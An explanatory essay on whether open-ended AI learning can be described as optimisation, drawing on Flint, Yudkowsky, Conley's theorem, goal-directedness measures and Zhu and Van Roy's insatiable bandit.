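# Can open-ended AI learning without a fixed objective be modelled as optimisation?

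## What do "optimisation" and "open-ended learning" mean?

Optimisation is the search for the best option among many, according to a rule that defines "best". Engineers use it to shape aircraft wings and timetable trains, and most machine learning depends on it. Training a neural network, for example, means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a measure of its errors. Open-ended learning seems different. Researchers use the term for artificial systems that keep producing new behaviours, problems or designs without arriving at a final answer, much as biological evolution and human technology have done.

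Whether the mathematics of optimisation can describe such systems depends a good deal on how "optimisation" and "open-ended learning" are defined, and neither term has a settled meaning. According to *Defining optimization*, a web page by researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are), there is not yet an accepted formal definition of an optimising system. After a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) reported in *Open-Ended Evolution* that the people who study open-endedness agree on little about how to define or measure it precisely.

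### Optimisation

In the textbook sense, an optimisation problem has a search space, which is the set of candidates, and an objective function, which gives each candidate a number. The task is to find a best point, which is a candidate that makes this number as large or as small as possible. The objective is fixed if someone specifies the function before the run and it doesn't change during the run.

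Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, works through a small case, a program that computes the square root of two. The search space is the number line and the objective function, which the program has to minimise, is

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

A square cannot be negative, so the lowest value is 0, which f reaches where x² = 2. The program finds this point by gradient descent. It starts from a guess, computes the slope of f there, which is 4x(x² − 2), takes a small step downhill and repeats. From a first guess of 1, with Flint's step size of 0.001, the slope is −4 and the guess moves to 1.004, then to about 1.008. After roughly 1,300 steps, x is about 1.41421356 and the slope is so close to zero that the loop stops. The process has an endpoint because f cannot be improved once it reaches its minimum.

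Flint points out that if somebody overwrites the current guess halfway through the run, the program still ends at the square root of two, because the next step starts downhill from the new guess. Most software would crash or print a wrong answer after such interference. Flint generalises from this example to define an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of states (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a larger set of states (the basin of attraction), and that keeps moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

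Flint lists every number the computer can store as a possible starting point for the program, but some of them don't lead to the square root of two. Starting at −1 leads to minus the square root of two. Starting at exactly 0 leaves the program stuck there because the slope is zero. Starting anywhere beyond about 22 makes each step overshoot further than the last, so the values grow without limit. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, because Flint stresses that every basin of attraction has limits.

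The definition covers much more than software. A tree counts because it grows towards its full size from many starting conditions and resumes growing if someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion do not count, because nudging one changes where the balls come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not count either, because the basin and the target are the same set of states, those in which the water is inside, so there is no movement from a large set into a small one. Flint looks only at how the whole system behaves in each case, so he does not need to find a part that does the optimising.

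Flint sets his account against an older one from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky starts from an agent, or something like an agent, that prefers some outcomes to others, and asks how unlikely it is that chance alone would have produced an outcome at least as good as the one that came about. The measure is

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (size of the whole space of outcomes ÷ size of the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

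Twenty bits correspond to hitting a target that a random guess would hit about one time in a million. For the square-root program, suppose that numbers closer to the true root are better, and that a random guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The program gets within a billionth of the root, which is about 30 bits. If the random guess could instead fall anywhere between 0 and 2,000, the same result would be about 40 bits. The figure therefore depends on how we define chance, and on a preference ordering that somebody has to supply or infer.

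Shane Legg, who had also worked on defining machine intelligence, made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's companion post *Optimization* (2008). He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to hit if the space slopes smoothly towards it, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how powerful a mind is. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem is different from the optimisation exerted in solving it. That reply seems fair for deciding whether optimisation took place, but weaker for ranking minds.

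A case can count as optimisation on one account but not the other. A lucky outcome that the slightest disturbance would have prevented may score highly on Yudkowsky's measure but fail Flint's test. A ball rolling into a wide valley passes Flint's test even if nobody prefers that it reach the bottom. Still, the difference is smaller than Flint suggests. In the same comment thread, Yudkowsky wrote that optimisation narrows the future down to one region from many different starting points, which is close to Flint's idea.

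Both accounts also need the target or preferences to stay fixed for some time. Flint requires the target set to be the same before and after the disturbance. Yudkowsky remarked that most of the things people find it useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than they are observed. A learner whose objective keeps changing will therefore be hard to fit into either account.

An optimising system does not need a best point, however. One of Flint's examples is a person working to make money. The target states are those in which the bank balance is high, and Flint adds in passing that there is no upper bound, only a continuous gradient. He still counts the person and the surrounding economy as an optimising system, since the person will get round a fair range of obstacles to earn more. This example strains the definition somewhat. One can name a target set for any sum, such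 as all the states with at least a million in the bank, but the person will pass through that set and keep going, so only the direction stays constant.

### Open-endedness

The informal idea is an endless supply of new and interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turn it into two conditions. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be game strategies, aircraft designs or scientific papers. An observer watches the sequence and, after the first t artifacts, has a statistical model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error the observer makes in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

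for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any later artifact, and a still less predictable one lies further on. The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues admit that "always" is strict, and they suggest a weaker version in which extra history may fail to help, so long as the probability of that stays below some chosen limit.

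A television showing random noise illustrates why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. An observer can learn the statistics of the noise, but after that no frame is more surprising than another, so the noise is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

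Whether a system looks open-ended depends heavily on the observer. AlphaZero, for example, is a program that teaches itself board games by playing against itself. An oracle that already knew perfect play in Go and measured AlphaZero against it would find nothing novel in the program's successive strategies. An average human player would find them novel early on but would at some point stop learning from them, because the style has become too strange to imitate. A strong professional falls between the two, and on the account of Hughes and colleagues, self-play in Go looks open-ended to such a person. They require the observer to fix the measure of error without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system, invent a fascinating sequence of its own and credit the system with it.

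Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, require much less. Their process generates tokens, which can be anything from observations to goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, it generates a token after t that is new to that observer. Such a process must generate infinitely many distinct tokens, because the condition can be applied repeatedly and each application adds at least one.

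This definition includes some very dull processes, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge. A sequence of goals in which an agent must count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 is open-ended for an undemanding observer. So is a sequence of target speeds that rise for ever towards the agent's top speed. The definition also doesn't require performance to improve, which they call its main limitation.

The definitions differ mainly in what they count as "new". Sigaud and colleagues let the observer decide, so an observer who counts every fresh pattern of static as new may call the noisy television open-ended. Hughes and colleagues tie novelty to failed prediction and also require learnability, which rules out the static. Their definition also rules out the counting goals for an observer who has spotted the rule, because every later goal is then perfectly predictable and none can be less predictable than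 the one before.

The two definitions also treat time differently. Sigaud and colleagues build an infinite horizon into theirs, although they concede that real agents have finite lives and that nobody can observe a process for ever to check that it qualifies. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended for a finite period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Allowing a finite period makes the definition easier to apply, but a process that is open-ended for a month may be an ordinary optimisation run that has not finished yet. The interesting case for the theory is the more demanding one, a process with no endpoint that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

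### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a system "has no objective" can mean that nobody has stated one, that the objective changes as the system runs, or that the system has no endpoint. Any of these can be true without the others. Flint's tree has no stated objective, but it stops growing at full size. A program that computes the square roots of two, three and five in turn and then halts has a changing objective, but it also has an endpoint.

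The square-root program is a useful baseline because none of the three claims is true of it. Its objective is explicit and fixed, and the program stops.

Another example is an agent that earns a reward equal to whatever whole number it writes down, and so learns to write ever larger ones. Its objective function, f(n) = n, never changes, but the problem has no best point because there is no largest whole number. Yudkowsky's measure still works quite well here. If chance would write 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on, then writing n scores n − 1 bits, and the score rises without limit. So the absence of an endpoint is no evidence that a process lacks a fixed objective. It also doesn't make the process open-ended in the demanding sense, because if the agent just adds one each time, an observer soon has nothing left to learn about it.

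Suppose a series of learners plays rock-paper-scissors, and each trains only against the one before it and adopts whatever move beats it. If the first learner plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each learner has a clear objective, which is to beat its predecessor, and each succeeds. The objective changes every time and the process never ends, but it produces nothing new after the first three rounds. Sigaud and colleagues likewise point out that any learner that switches forever between a finite number of strategies never settles down but never produces anything new either.

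Yudkowsky considered a biological version of the rock-paper-scissors line, in which one variant of a gene may beat another, which beats a third, which beats the original. He concluded that one cannot read such a system as optimising while it goes round its cycle, unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves. A preference ordering has to be transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C), and a cycle is not. The rock-paper-scissors line does not meet Flint's definition either, because all three moves belong to the cycle, so there is no small target set within a larger basin. He found the same fault with the bottle cap. However, he does allow a repeating loop to serve as a target set, so a game with a richer range of strategies might pass his test if disturbed play returned to one particular loop.

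A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours. The prisoner will choose differently each time, and this may be perfectly efficient, because what the prisoner needs most depends on what came last. Choices that go round in a circle can therefore serve a fixed objective, once we consider more of the situation than the choices themselves. The rock-paper-scissors line as described has no such hidden objective, but in a real learning system it may be hard to tell whether there is one.

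### Three possible answers

One answer is that open-ended learning can be modelled as optimisation because a fixed rule or measure, the outer objective, generates or selects the changing objectives. The rock-paper-scissors line has such a rule ("beat the last player"), but the rule does not rank the moves, so anyone who gives this answer has to say what the outer objective measures and why the process improves on it. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether one can ever optimise directly for open-endedness. The answer may also be too easy to give, since after any course of events one can claim that exactly this outcome was the goal.

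A more cautious answer is that such learning is optimisation only if we extend the theory. The number-writing agent requires a small extension, from reaching a best point to improving without limit. A learner whose objective changes requires a larger one, because we must define success over a whole run when the standard at the end differs from the one at the start.

The remaining answer is no. On this view, each step may be optimisation but the process as a whole is not, and describing it as optimisation will lead to bad predictions. Norman Packard gave this view some support at the York workshop. Taylor and colleagues report him as saying that evolution behaves somewhat like an attractor (the dynamical systems term for what Flint calls a target configuration set) over short periods, but that over longer periods instabilities break the pattern and bring innovation. If he is right, Flint's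 definition may fit many short stretches of an evolving system's history but not the whole of it.

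## Can every process be described as optimising something?

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times. Define a function that gives the resulting sequence of heads and tails the value 1 and every other sequence the value 0. No sequence can score higher than 1, so the sequence that occurred maximises the function. We can construct a function in the same way for a thunderstorm or a training run. This is the triviality argument. Some function always fits what happened, so we learn nothing from being told that open-ended learning maximises something.

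*Defining optimization* compares this with the familiar point that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser values it). The page accepts that a good definition has to deal with this argument, but does not treat it as a serious threat.

An even simpler version assigns every outcome a value of zero. No action is then better than any other, so whatever a system does is optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites this as a classic result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that anything counts as an agent if we may give it a constant utility function, and that such a model makes no false predictions but also no substantive ones.

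The coin function has a similar defect. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so producing the observed one scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. But it also takes 10 bits to specify which sequence is the target, and nobody could have identified it before the flips except by luck. By contrast, a few lines of code written before the run reproduce all of the roughly 1,300 guesses made by the program that finds the square root of two.

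So the triviality argument is sound, but it shows only that every process can be described as optimising some function. The difficulty is in telling whether that function is worth knowing about.

### The debate under Flint's essay

Flint's definition uses a target configuration set rather than a utility function. In the comments, one reader asked what it means for a system to "evolve towards" that set. Either the system has to reach the set, or we need a way to tell whether it is getting closer. If that means ranking all the configurations, the reader saw little point in also dividing them into targets and non-targets, and suggested using a utility function while keeping Flint's requirement about disturbances. The reader gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. This traveller has no target states, because they will try to go faster whatever speed they reach.

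Flint objected that every system would then be an optimising system, since we can always invent a preference ordering that fits. The reader doubted this and described a box with a rock in it, in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock outside the box, nothing happens in response. Only a constant utility function fits this system, and if that counts as optimisation, so must the trivial case of Flint's definition, in which every state is a target state.

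Flint agreed. In his terms, the target set for the rock is as large as the basin of attraction, so the degree of optimisation is zero. He now thought a definition based on preferences was possible, provided it came with a measure of degree that is zero for a constant function.

He also raised a harder case. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and by the second law of thermodynamics it tends to rise in any closed system. If utility is proportional to entropy, every closed physical system is an optimiser. Flint answered that this utility function is extremely flat, because most configurations are disordered and have almost the same value. He asked whether anyone knew a way to measure this flatness, and noted that the traveller makes it harder to find one, since there is no peak whose width one could measure.

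Another reader argued the same point with the examples of leaves rotting, people becoming wrinkled and hot rocks cooling to the temperature of the air. Flint replied that these are all increases in entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the whole space. The reader then offered a leaf that turns yellow in the sun, a knife that gets blunter with use and a spaceship leaving Earth. Flint's reply might also cover the spaceship, since nearly all of space is far from Earth, but it is much less clear how to count the ways a leaf can be yellow.

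The same reader also questioned Flint's claim that the billiard balls are not an optimising system. If the target is any arrangement in which all the balls are still, they reach it even after a nudge. Flint conceded that the table is then an optimising system. The balls behave identically in both cases, so whether the table counts as an optimising system depends on which target set the observer picks.

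The measured amount of optimisation also depends on how the observer describes the system. Another commenter pointed out that one can add any number of dummy dimensions that reset to zero at every step. If these are on-off switches, each one doubles the number of starting configurations without enlarging the target set, so a hundred switches add a hundred bits of apparent optimisation. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the system, but suspected that two observers could still disagree about which one that is.

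*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* uses the square-root program again to show that counting fails in infinite spaces. The numbers in a small interval around the root can be paired one to one with all the positive numbers, so by that count the target is no smaller than the basin. We could compare lengths instead, but lengths change when we rescale the number line.

The reader who proposed the rock preferred to define optimisation by the computation a system does rather than by outcomes. The reader's first attempt defined an optimiser as something that plans towards a goal by using abstractions. This excludes rocks and rotting leaves but, as the reader admitted, it also excludes biological evolution. That is a serious problem here because evolution is the standard example of an open-ended process. A definition that excludes evolution from the start can't help us find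 out whether such processes optimise.

### Conley's theorem

A mathematical result published by C. C. Conley in 1978 seems to give the opposite answer, that nearly everything optimises something. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) surveys the work that has followed from it. The result concerns systems whose state changes continuously over time according to a fixed law, within a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own edges).

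Conley divided the states of such a system into two kinds. A state is chain recurrent if we can return to it by following the system's motion and making occasional jumps, however small the jumps must be and however long we must wait between them. All other states are "gradient-like". The theorem states that every such system has a continuous function of the state that strictly falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set and stays constant along every path inside it. A function that never rises as the system runs is called a Lyapunov function.

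Bernardi and colleagues begin with a point that moves along the line from 0 to π at speed sin x. It rests only at the two ends and drifts towards π from anywhere between them. As x goes from 0 to π, cos x falls from 1 to −1, at the rate sin² x, so we could say that the point is minimising cos x. This would be more than a trick like the coin function, because the same function works from every starting place and so still applies after somebody moves the point. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (2007) describes an extension of Conley's decomposition to systems subject to chance, so noise alone need not rule out applying it to a learning system.

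Where the function is constant, it can't be used to predict what a system does next. This includes cycles, which are chain recurrent because a system on a cycle returns to its starting point without any jumps. In the line of rock-paper-scissors learners, for example, each learner beats the one before. If the function never rises, then its value at rock is at least its value at paper, which is at least its value at scissors, which is at least its value at rock, so all three values are equal. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) applies the same division to the dynamics of games, where cycles are common.

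The chain recurrent set can also be the entire space, even if the motion seems to have a direction. In another example from Bernardi and colleagues, a point travels one way round a circle but stops for good if it reaches a certain arc. Small jumps can carry it across the arc and back to where it started, so every state is chain recurrent and Conley's function is constant everywhere. Yet a different Lyapunov function falls wherever the point moves. A stricter definition of chain recurrence, which limits the total length of the jumps, fixes this case. Albert Fathi and Pierre Pageault proved a corresponding theorem for this definition in 2015, for systems that move in discrete steps, but which states count as recurrent then depends on how we measure distance.

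It is also instructive to see how Conley built his function. He considered each attractor together with its repeller (the states whose paths never settle into the attractor). He scored each state x by its distance d to the attractor A relative to its distance to the repeller A*:

d(x, A) ÷ (d(x, A) + d(x, A*))

He then took the highest score that the system would reach after leaving x, averaged this along the path with weights that shrink over time, and combined the results for all the attractors. To compute the function, we must already know where the system goes from every state, so it is a poor candidate for an objective that explains the behaviour, although it is an excellent summary once we understand the behaviour.

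The theorem also requires a compact space. The agent that writes ever larger whole numbers moves off towards infinity, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though it obviously has a direction. We could give any process a direction by adding a clock to its state, because time always increases. But that would also work for the rock in the empty universe, so it brings back the triviality argument.

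### Measuring what a goal explains

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating something as having goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. On this view, we should ask how much better we can predict the behaviour once we know the goal, rather than whether some goal fits the behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a contest between two kinds of description. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal and works out what a nearly rational agent would do to achieve it. Write G for the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and D for the same figure for the device descriptions. If neither kind has a head start, then

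P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

For instance, if G is one in a hundred and D is one in ten thousand, the probability that we are looking at an agent is about 99%. In the most general version, each description starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. A goal that encodes the whole run, like the coin function, has such a long description that it gets almost no weight.

Orseau and colleagues borrow three examples from Dennett. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain that directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Describing the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to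 win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

They also tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent's goal in this world is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different devices. The method attributed some paths to agents and others, such as following the walls, to devices.

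The part of Orseau and colleagues' work most useful for open-ended learning is its treatment of agents whose goals change. Their model lets the goal switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Over ten steps, a description in which the goal never changes keeps 1/11 of its weight. A description in which it changes at every step keeps about one part in 40 million, even before accounting for the probability of each new goal. They conclude that something can switch goals and still count as an agent as long as the switches are rare. A changing objective therefore doesn't make a description empty, but each change lowers the description's weight.

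The penalty depends on adjustable weights, however. When Orseau and colleagues considered weights that penalise slow computation, they saw that the method might classify nearly everything as an agent, because it doesn't penalise agents for the computation that planning requires. Their remedy was to double the length penalty on goals. That is reasonable, but it shows how much the classification can depend on the observer's choice of weights.

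MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right (S) and then moves one way or the other (D). Imagine a model mouse that wants the cheese and has a level of competence β. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably. Write π_β(D | S) for the probability that the model mouse makes move D. The goal-directedness of the real mouse is

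max over β of E[ log π_β(D | S) − log ½ ]

where E is the average over what the real mouse does and ½ is the probability that a random guess gives to each move. In other words, we choose the competence level that fits best and see by how much the goal then improves our predictions.

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes there scores 0.69. These scores use natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals one bit, which is the amount needed to record a left-or-right move. If we know the goal of the mouse that always goes to the cheese, we therefore don't need to record its moves. For the 80% mouse, knowing the goal saves about 0.28 bits a move, or 28 bits over a hundred trials, so a goal that took more than 28 bits to state would make the whole description longer.

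This comes close to the measure Flint was looking for. If utility is constant, the model mouse moves at random at every level of competence, so the score is zero. The score is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect. Very easy goals score low. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the best possible agent's score for pursuing a goal fell as they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, because more ways of behaving would have done well.

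But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search found a narrower goal, made up of just those squares, that fitted its behaviour better than its real goal did.

The triviality argument can return in full if we choose the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, given a rich enough choice of utility functions. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. Their solution is to define utility over other things, such as where the mouse ends up, and they mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. They also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores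 if a small early difference leads them into different situations. Interventions might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the usual circumstances, but MacDermott and colleagues left that to future work.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that this measure is too permissive unless we qualify it, and that it handles unreachable goals badly. A mouse in a grid with no cheese scores zero for wanting cheese, although we may want to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues more generally that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. The examples above largely support this, since the verdict changed with the variables, the weights and the target set. But once an observer has committed to a reference point, the resulting predictions can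 be wrong, which was never possible with the coin function.

### A working test

Together, these arguments suggest a test for whether describing a process as optimisation is informative. The objective must be stated before the run, be shorter than a record of the run, and predict what the process does after a disturbance. None of the works discussed here proposes the test in this form.

Requiring the objective to be stated in advance rules out the coin function and the narrower goal in the grid world. For a computer program, it is usually easy to check whether this was done, because the programmer wrote the objective down. Biological evolution has no written objective, but a biologist can propose one from one period of its history and test it on another.

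The condition on length has to cover everything needed to make the predictions, including the search method and any changes of objective during the run. Otherwise one could state a short objective and hide the record of the run in the rest of the description.

The kinds of disturbance that count also need to be named beforehand. Every optimising system fails under some disturbance (unplugging the computer stops the square-root program), so otherwise someone defending the claim that a system optimises could dismiss any failure as the result of the wrong kind of disturbance.

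The square-root program passes the test. So does the blunt knife, because "use makes it blunter" is short, can be stated in advance and still holds after someone sharpens the blade. The test is meant to show whether a description is informative, and even an uninteresting one can be. *Defining optimization* accepts a similar consequence, that even very simple systems with attractors are optimisers, just not interesting ones. A system can also pass when a mechanical description would do just as well, as the thermostat shows.

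Before we apply the test, we must be clear whether the claim concerns each step or the process as a whole, because the results can differ. In the rock-paper-scissors line, the claim that each learner beats the one before it passes, because if we replace the current learner with one that plays scissors, the next will play rock. The claim that the whole line is improving at the game fails, because no ranking of the moves predicts what comes next. For the agent that writes ever larger numbers, the same objective passes at both levels, because if someone resets its last number to 3, it starts writing larger numbers again from there.

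## Can a fixed objective lead to learning that never ends?

The agent that writes ever larger whole numbers has a fixed objective and no endpoint, but it has almost nothing to learn. A more interesting case would be a fixed objective that a learner can keep improving on only by continuing to learn.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, construct a case in which a fixed objective leads to learning that never ends. They use bandit problems, where an agent picks an action, or "arm", in each round and receives a reward. The average reward of each action depends on fixed facts about the environment, written θ, which the agent doesn't know at the start. Only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

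### How much knowledge a reward requires

The size of a reward doesn't tell us how much an agent had to learn to earn it. Zhu and Van Roy therefore define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ:

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the action depends on the facts. The bit-equivalent is therefore the least an agent could know about the facts and still earn ρ on average.

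Suppose a coin flip decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. An agent that doesn't know the result earns ½ on average, so the bit-equivalent of ½ is zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent must know the result, which is one bit of information. For the number-writing agent, every reward has a bit-equivalent of zero, because it can write down a million without knowing any hidden fact.

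Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T rounds, grows at least in proportion to T. They prefer this to the definitions of Hughes et al. and Sigaud et al. because an agent can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything.

Most familiar bandits fail the condition. With ten arms, for example, specifying which arm to pull never takes more than about 3.3 bits, even if the agent learns far more than that. If each arm gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, with no noise, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places of that arm's reward. But the extra digits are useless once the agent knows which arm is best.

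In a finite-dimensional linear bandit, an action is a list of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them plus random noise, with d unknown weights. More rounds only refine the agent's estimates of the same d weights. If the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), the total information the agent can gather over T rounds grows no faster than d log T, which is much more slowly than T.

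A Gaussian-process bandit replaces the weights with an unknown reward curve over a bounded region. The curve has infinitely many features to learn, but under the standard assumptions the later ones are too small to detect through the noise. The information gained per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

Infinitely many arms don't help either, if their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. After T rounds the agent has tried at most T arms, and it has no reason to prefer one untried arm to another. Naming the best arm it has tried takes at most log₂ T bits, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. The same bound holds if the distribution has no upper limit, so even unbounded reward with infinitely many arms isn't enough.

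In that last case, however, the agent can keep finding better arms forever, though more and more rarely. A fixed objective can therefore lead to learning that never ends, at least in a weak sense. Zhu and Van Roy also require useful knowledge to keep accumulating at a steady rate, which is a reasonable threshold but not the only possible one.

### The insatiable linear bandit

Their example of an environment that meets the condition can be pictured as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed, hidden value, drawn independently from N(−1, 1), a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and the reward is the sum of their values plus noise.

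A switch that the agent turns on blindly costs 1 on average. But about 16% of the switches have positive values. If the agent knows a switch's value, it can leave the switch off when the value is negative, so the switch is worth

E[max(θᵢ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

in every round, where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

Suppose there is no noise. An agent could then test one new switch each round while leaving on all the good ones it has found. After testing t switches, it can expect 0.083t − 1 in the next round. It loses at first and breaks even once it has tested 12 switches. It can expect about 7.3 per round after 100 switches and about 82 after 1,000. The expected gains from each test make up for its expected loss after about 12 more rounds, and there is always another switch to test.

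Improvement in this environment always requires knowledge. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information about the switches. An expected reward of 8.3 therefore requires at least 24 bits. Knowing which of the first 100 switches have positive values, which is about 63 bits of information, would be enough to achieve it.

Standard methods such as the bandit algorithm Thompson sampling fail here. Thompson sampling randomly draws one set of values consistent with what the agent has seen so far, and acts as if those values were true. Each untested switch has a 16% chance of appearing worth turning on in that draw. Since there are infinitely many untested switches, the algorithm selects infinitely many to turn on, which the rules don't allow.

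Restricting the algorithm to the first M switches makes its choices legal, but they are still poor if M is large. The algorithm turns on about 16% of the untested switches, and each of these loses it 1 on average. With 1,000 untested switches, its expected loss in a round is about 159, and this loss grows without limit as M increases. If M is small and stays fixed, the agent can learn those switches well, but its choices can never draw on more than M bits.

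Zhu and Van Roy's solution is to let M grow. Their agent divides the run into stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Within each stretch, it applies Thompson sampling to a fixed number of switches, equal to a small fraction of the stretch's length (but at least one). This gives it time to learn about those switches before it takes on more. Its total reward grows in proportion to T², so the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to T. Zhu and Van Roy prove that no agent can achieve a faster rate.

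The proof's inequalities require the fraction to be below about one switch per 18,000 rounds, although an agent could probably expand much faster in practice. The designer also has to supply the schedule, which Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge could make the method fragile. Their definition covers only bandits, so it doesn't yet apply to environments where actions have lasting effects or the rules change.

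The reward doesn't need to be unbounded. In a second version, the sum x of the chosen values passes through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the expected reward always lies between 0 and 1. Reaching an expected reward of 0.99 takes at least 11 bits, and 0.999 takes at least 18. Each further 9 adds at least 6.6 bits to this lower bound, and an agent can keep adding 9s at a steady rate. The learning never ends, but it soon makes only a tiny difference to the reward. An environment can therefore be open-ended by this measure even when the improvements are too small for most people to care about.

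In both versions, describing the agent as maximising reward passes the working test for an informative description. The reward rule is short, and the designer states it before the run. If someone erased the agent's record of a switch, we could predict from the rule and the search method that the agent would eventually test that switch again.

An observer might still find the process dull, because every discovery is of the same kind. The example shows that learning under a fixed objective can be endless, but not that it can produce the variety people associate with evolution or technology.

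### When the best learners never stop

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and bandits are its simplest case. The usual aim is to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions), after which the agent can stop learning. This aim is wrong for continual reinforcement learning problems, which *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines as those in which the best agents never stop learning.

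The formal definition starts with a "basis", which is a set of ways of behaving, such as those given by every possible setting of a particular neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. An agent stops learning if, from some moment on, it behaves exactly as one member of the basis would. An agent is a continual learning agent if it can be described as switching between members of the basis and it never stops learning, whatever happens during the run. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if every agent with the highest possible performance is a continual learning agent.

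Under the definition, the objective can stay fixed. Abel and colleagues assume that a single reward function captures all the agent's goals, and that performance always lies between two fixed limits. The best possible performance can therefore be finite, but the agent must keep switching between policies forever to achieve it.

One example is a set of ten grid mazes with different walls and rewards. At every step, the environment switches to another maze with probability 0.001. The agent can see its position but not which maze it is in. The best policy for one maze is no longer best after a switch, so an agent that settles on one policy cannot be optimal.

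Abel and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and adjusts those estimates after every step. One version kept the size of its adjustments constant, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. The version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average over 250 runs, a result they call unsurprising.

The mazes are useful for separating two levels of objective. The current objective changes whenever the maze does, because each maze has its own rewards. But the outer objective, the average reward over the whole run, remains the same. (How to judge an agent in hindsight when nobody can specify such an average in advance is a separate problem.)

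Endless learning also doesn't have to produce anything new. An agent that adjusts its policy after every switch may keep relearning the same ten mazes forever. It would then be a continual learner without being open-ended, much like the line of rock-paper-scissors players.

The main difficulty with the definition is that whether an agent counts as still learning depends on the basis. Suppose we add to the basis a policy that uses recent rewards to identify which maze it is in and then takes the best route. An agent that followed this policy for ever would count as having stopped learning, even though its behaviour would look just as adaptive as before. Abel and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, changing the basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They also prove that we can describe any agent as searching through some basis, and that there are infinitely many to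 choose from.

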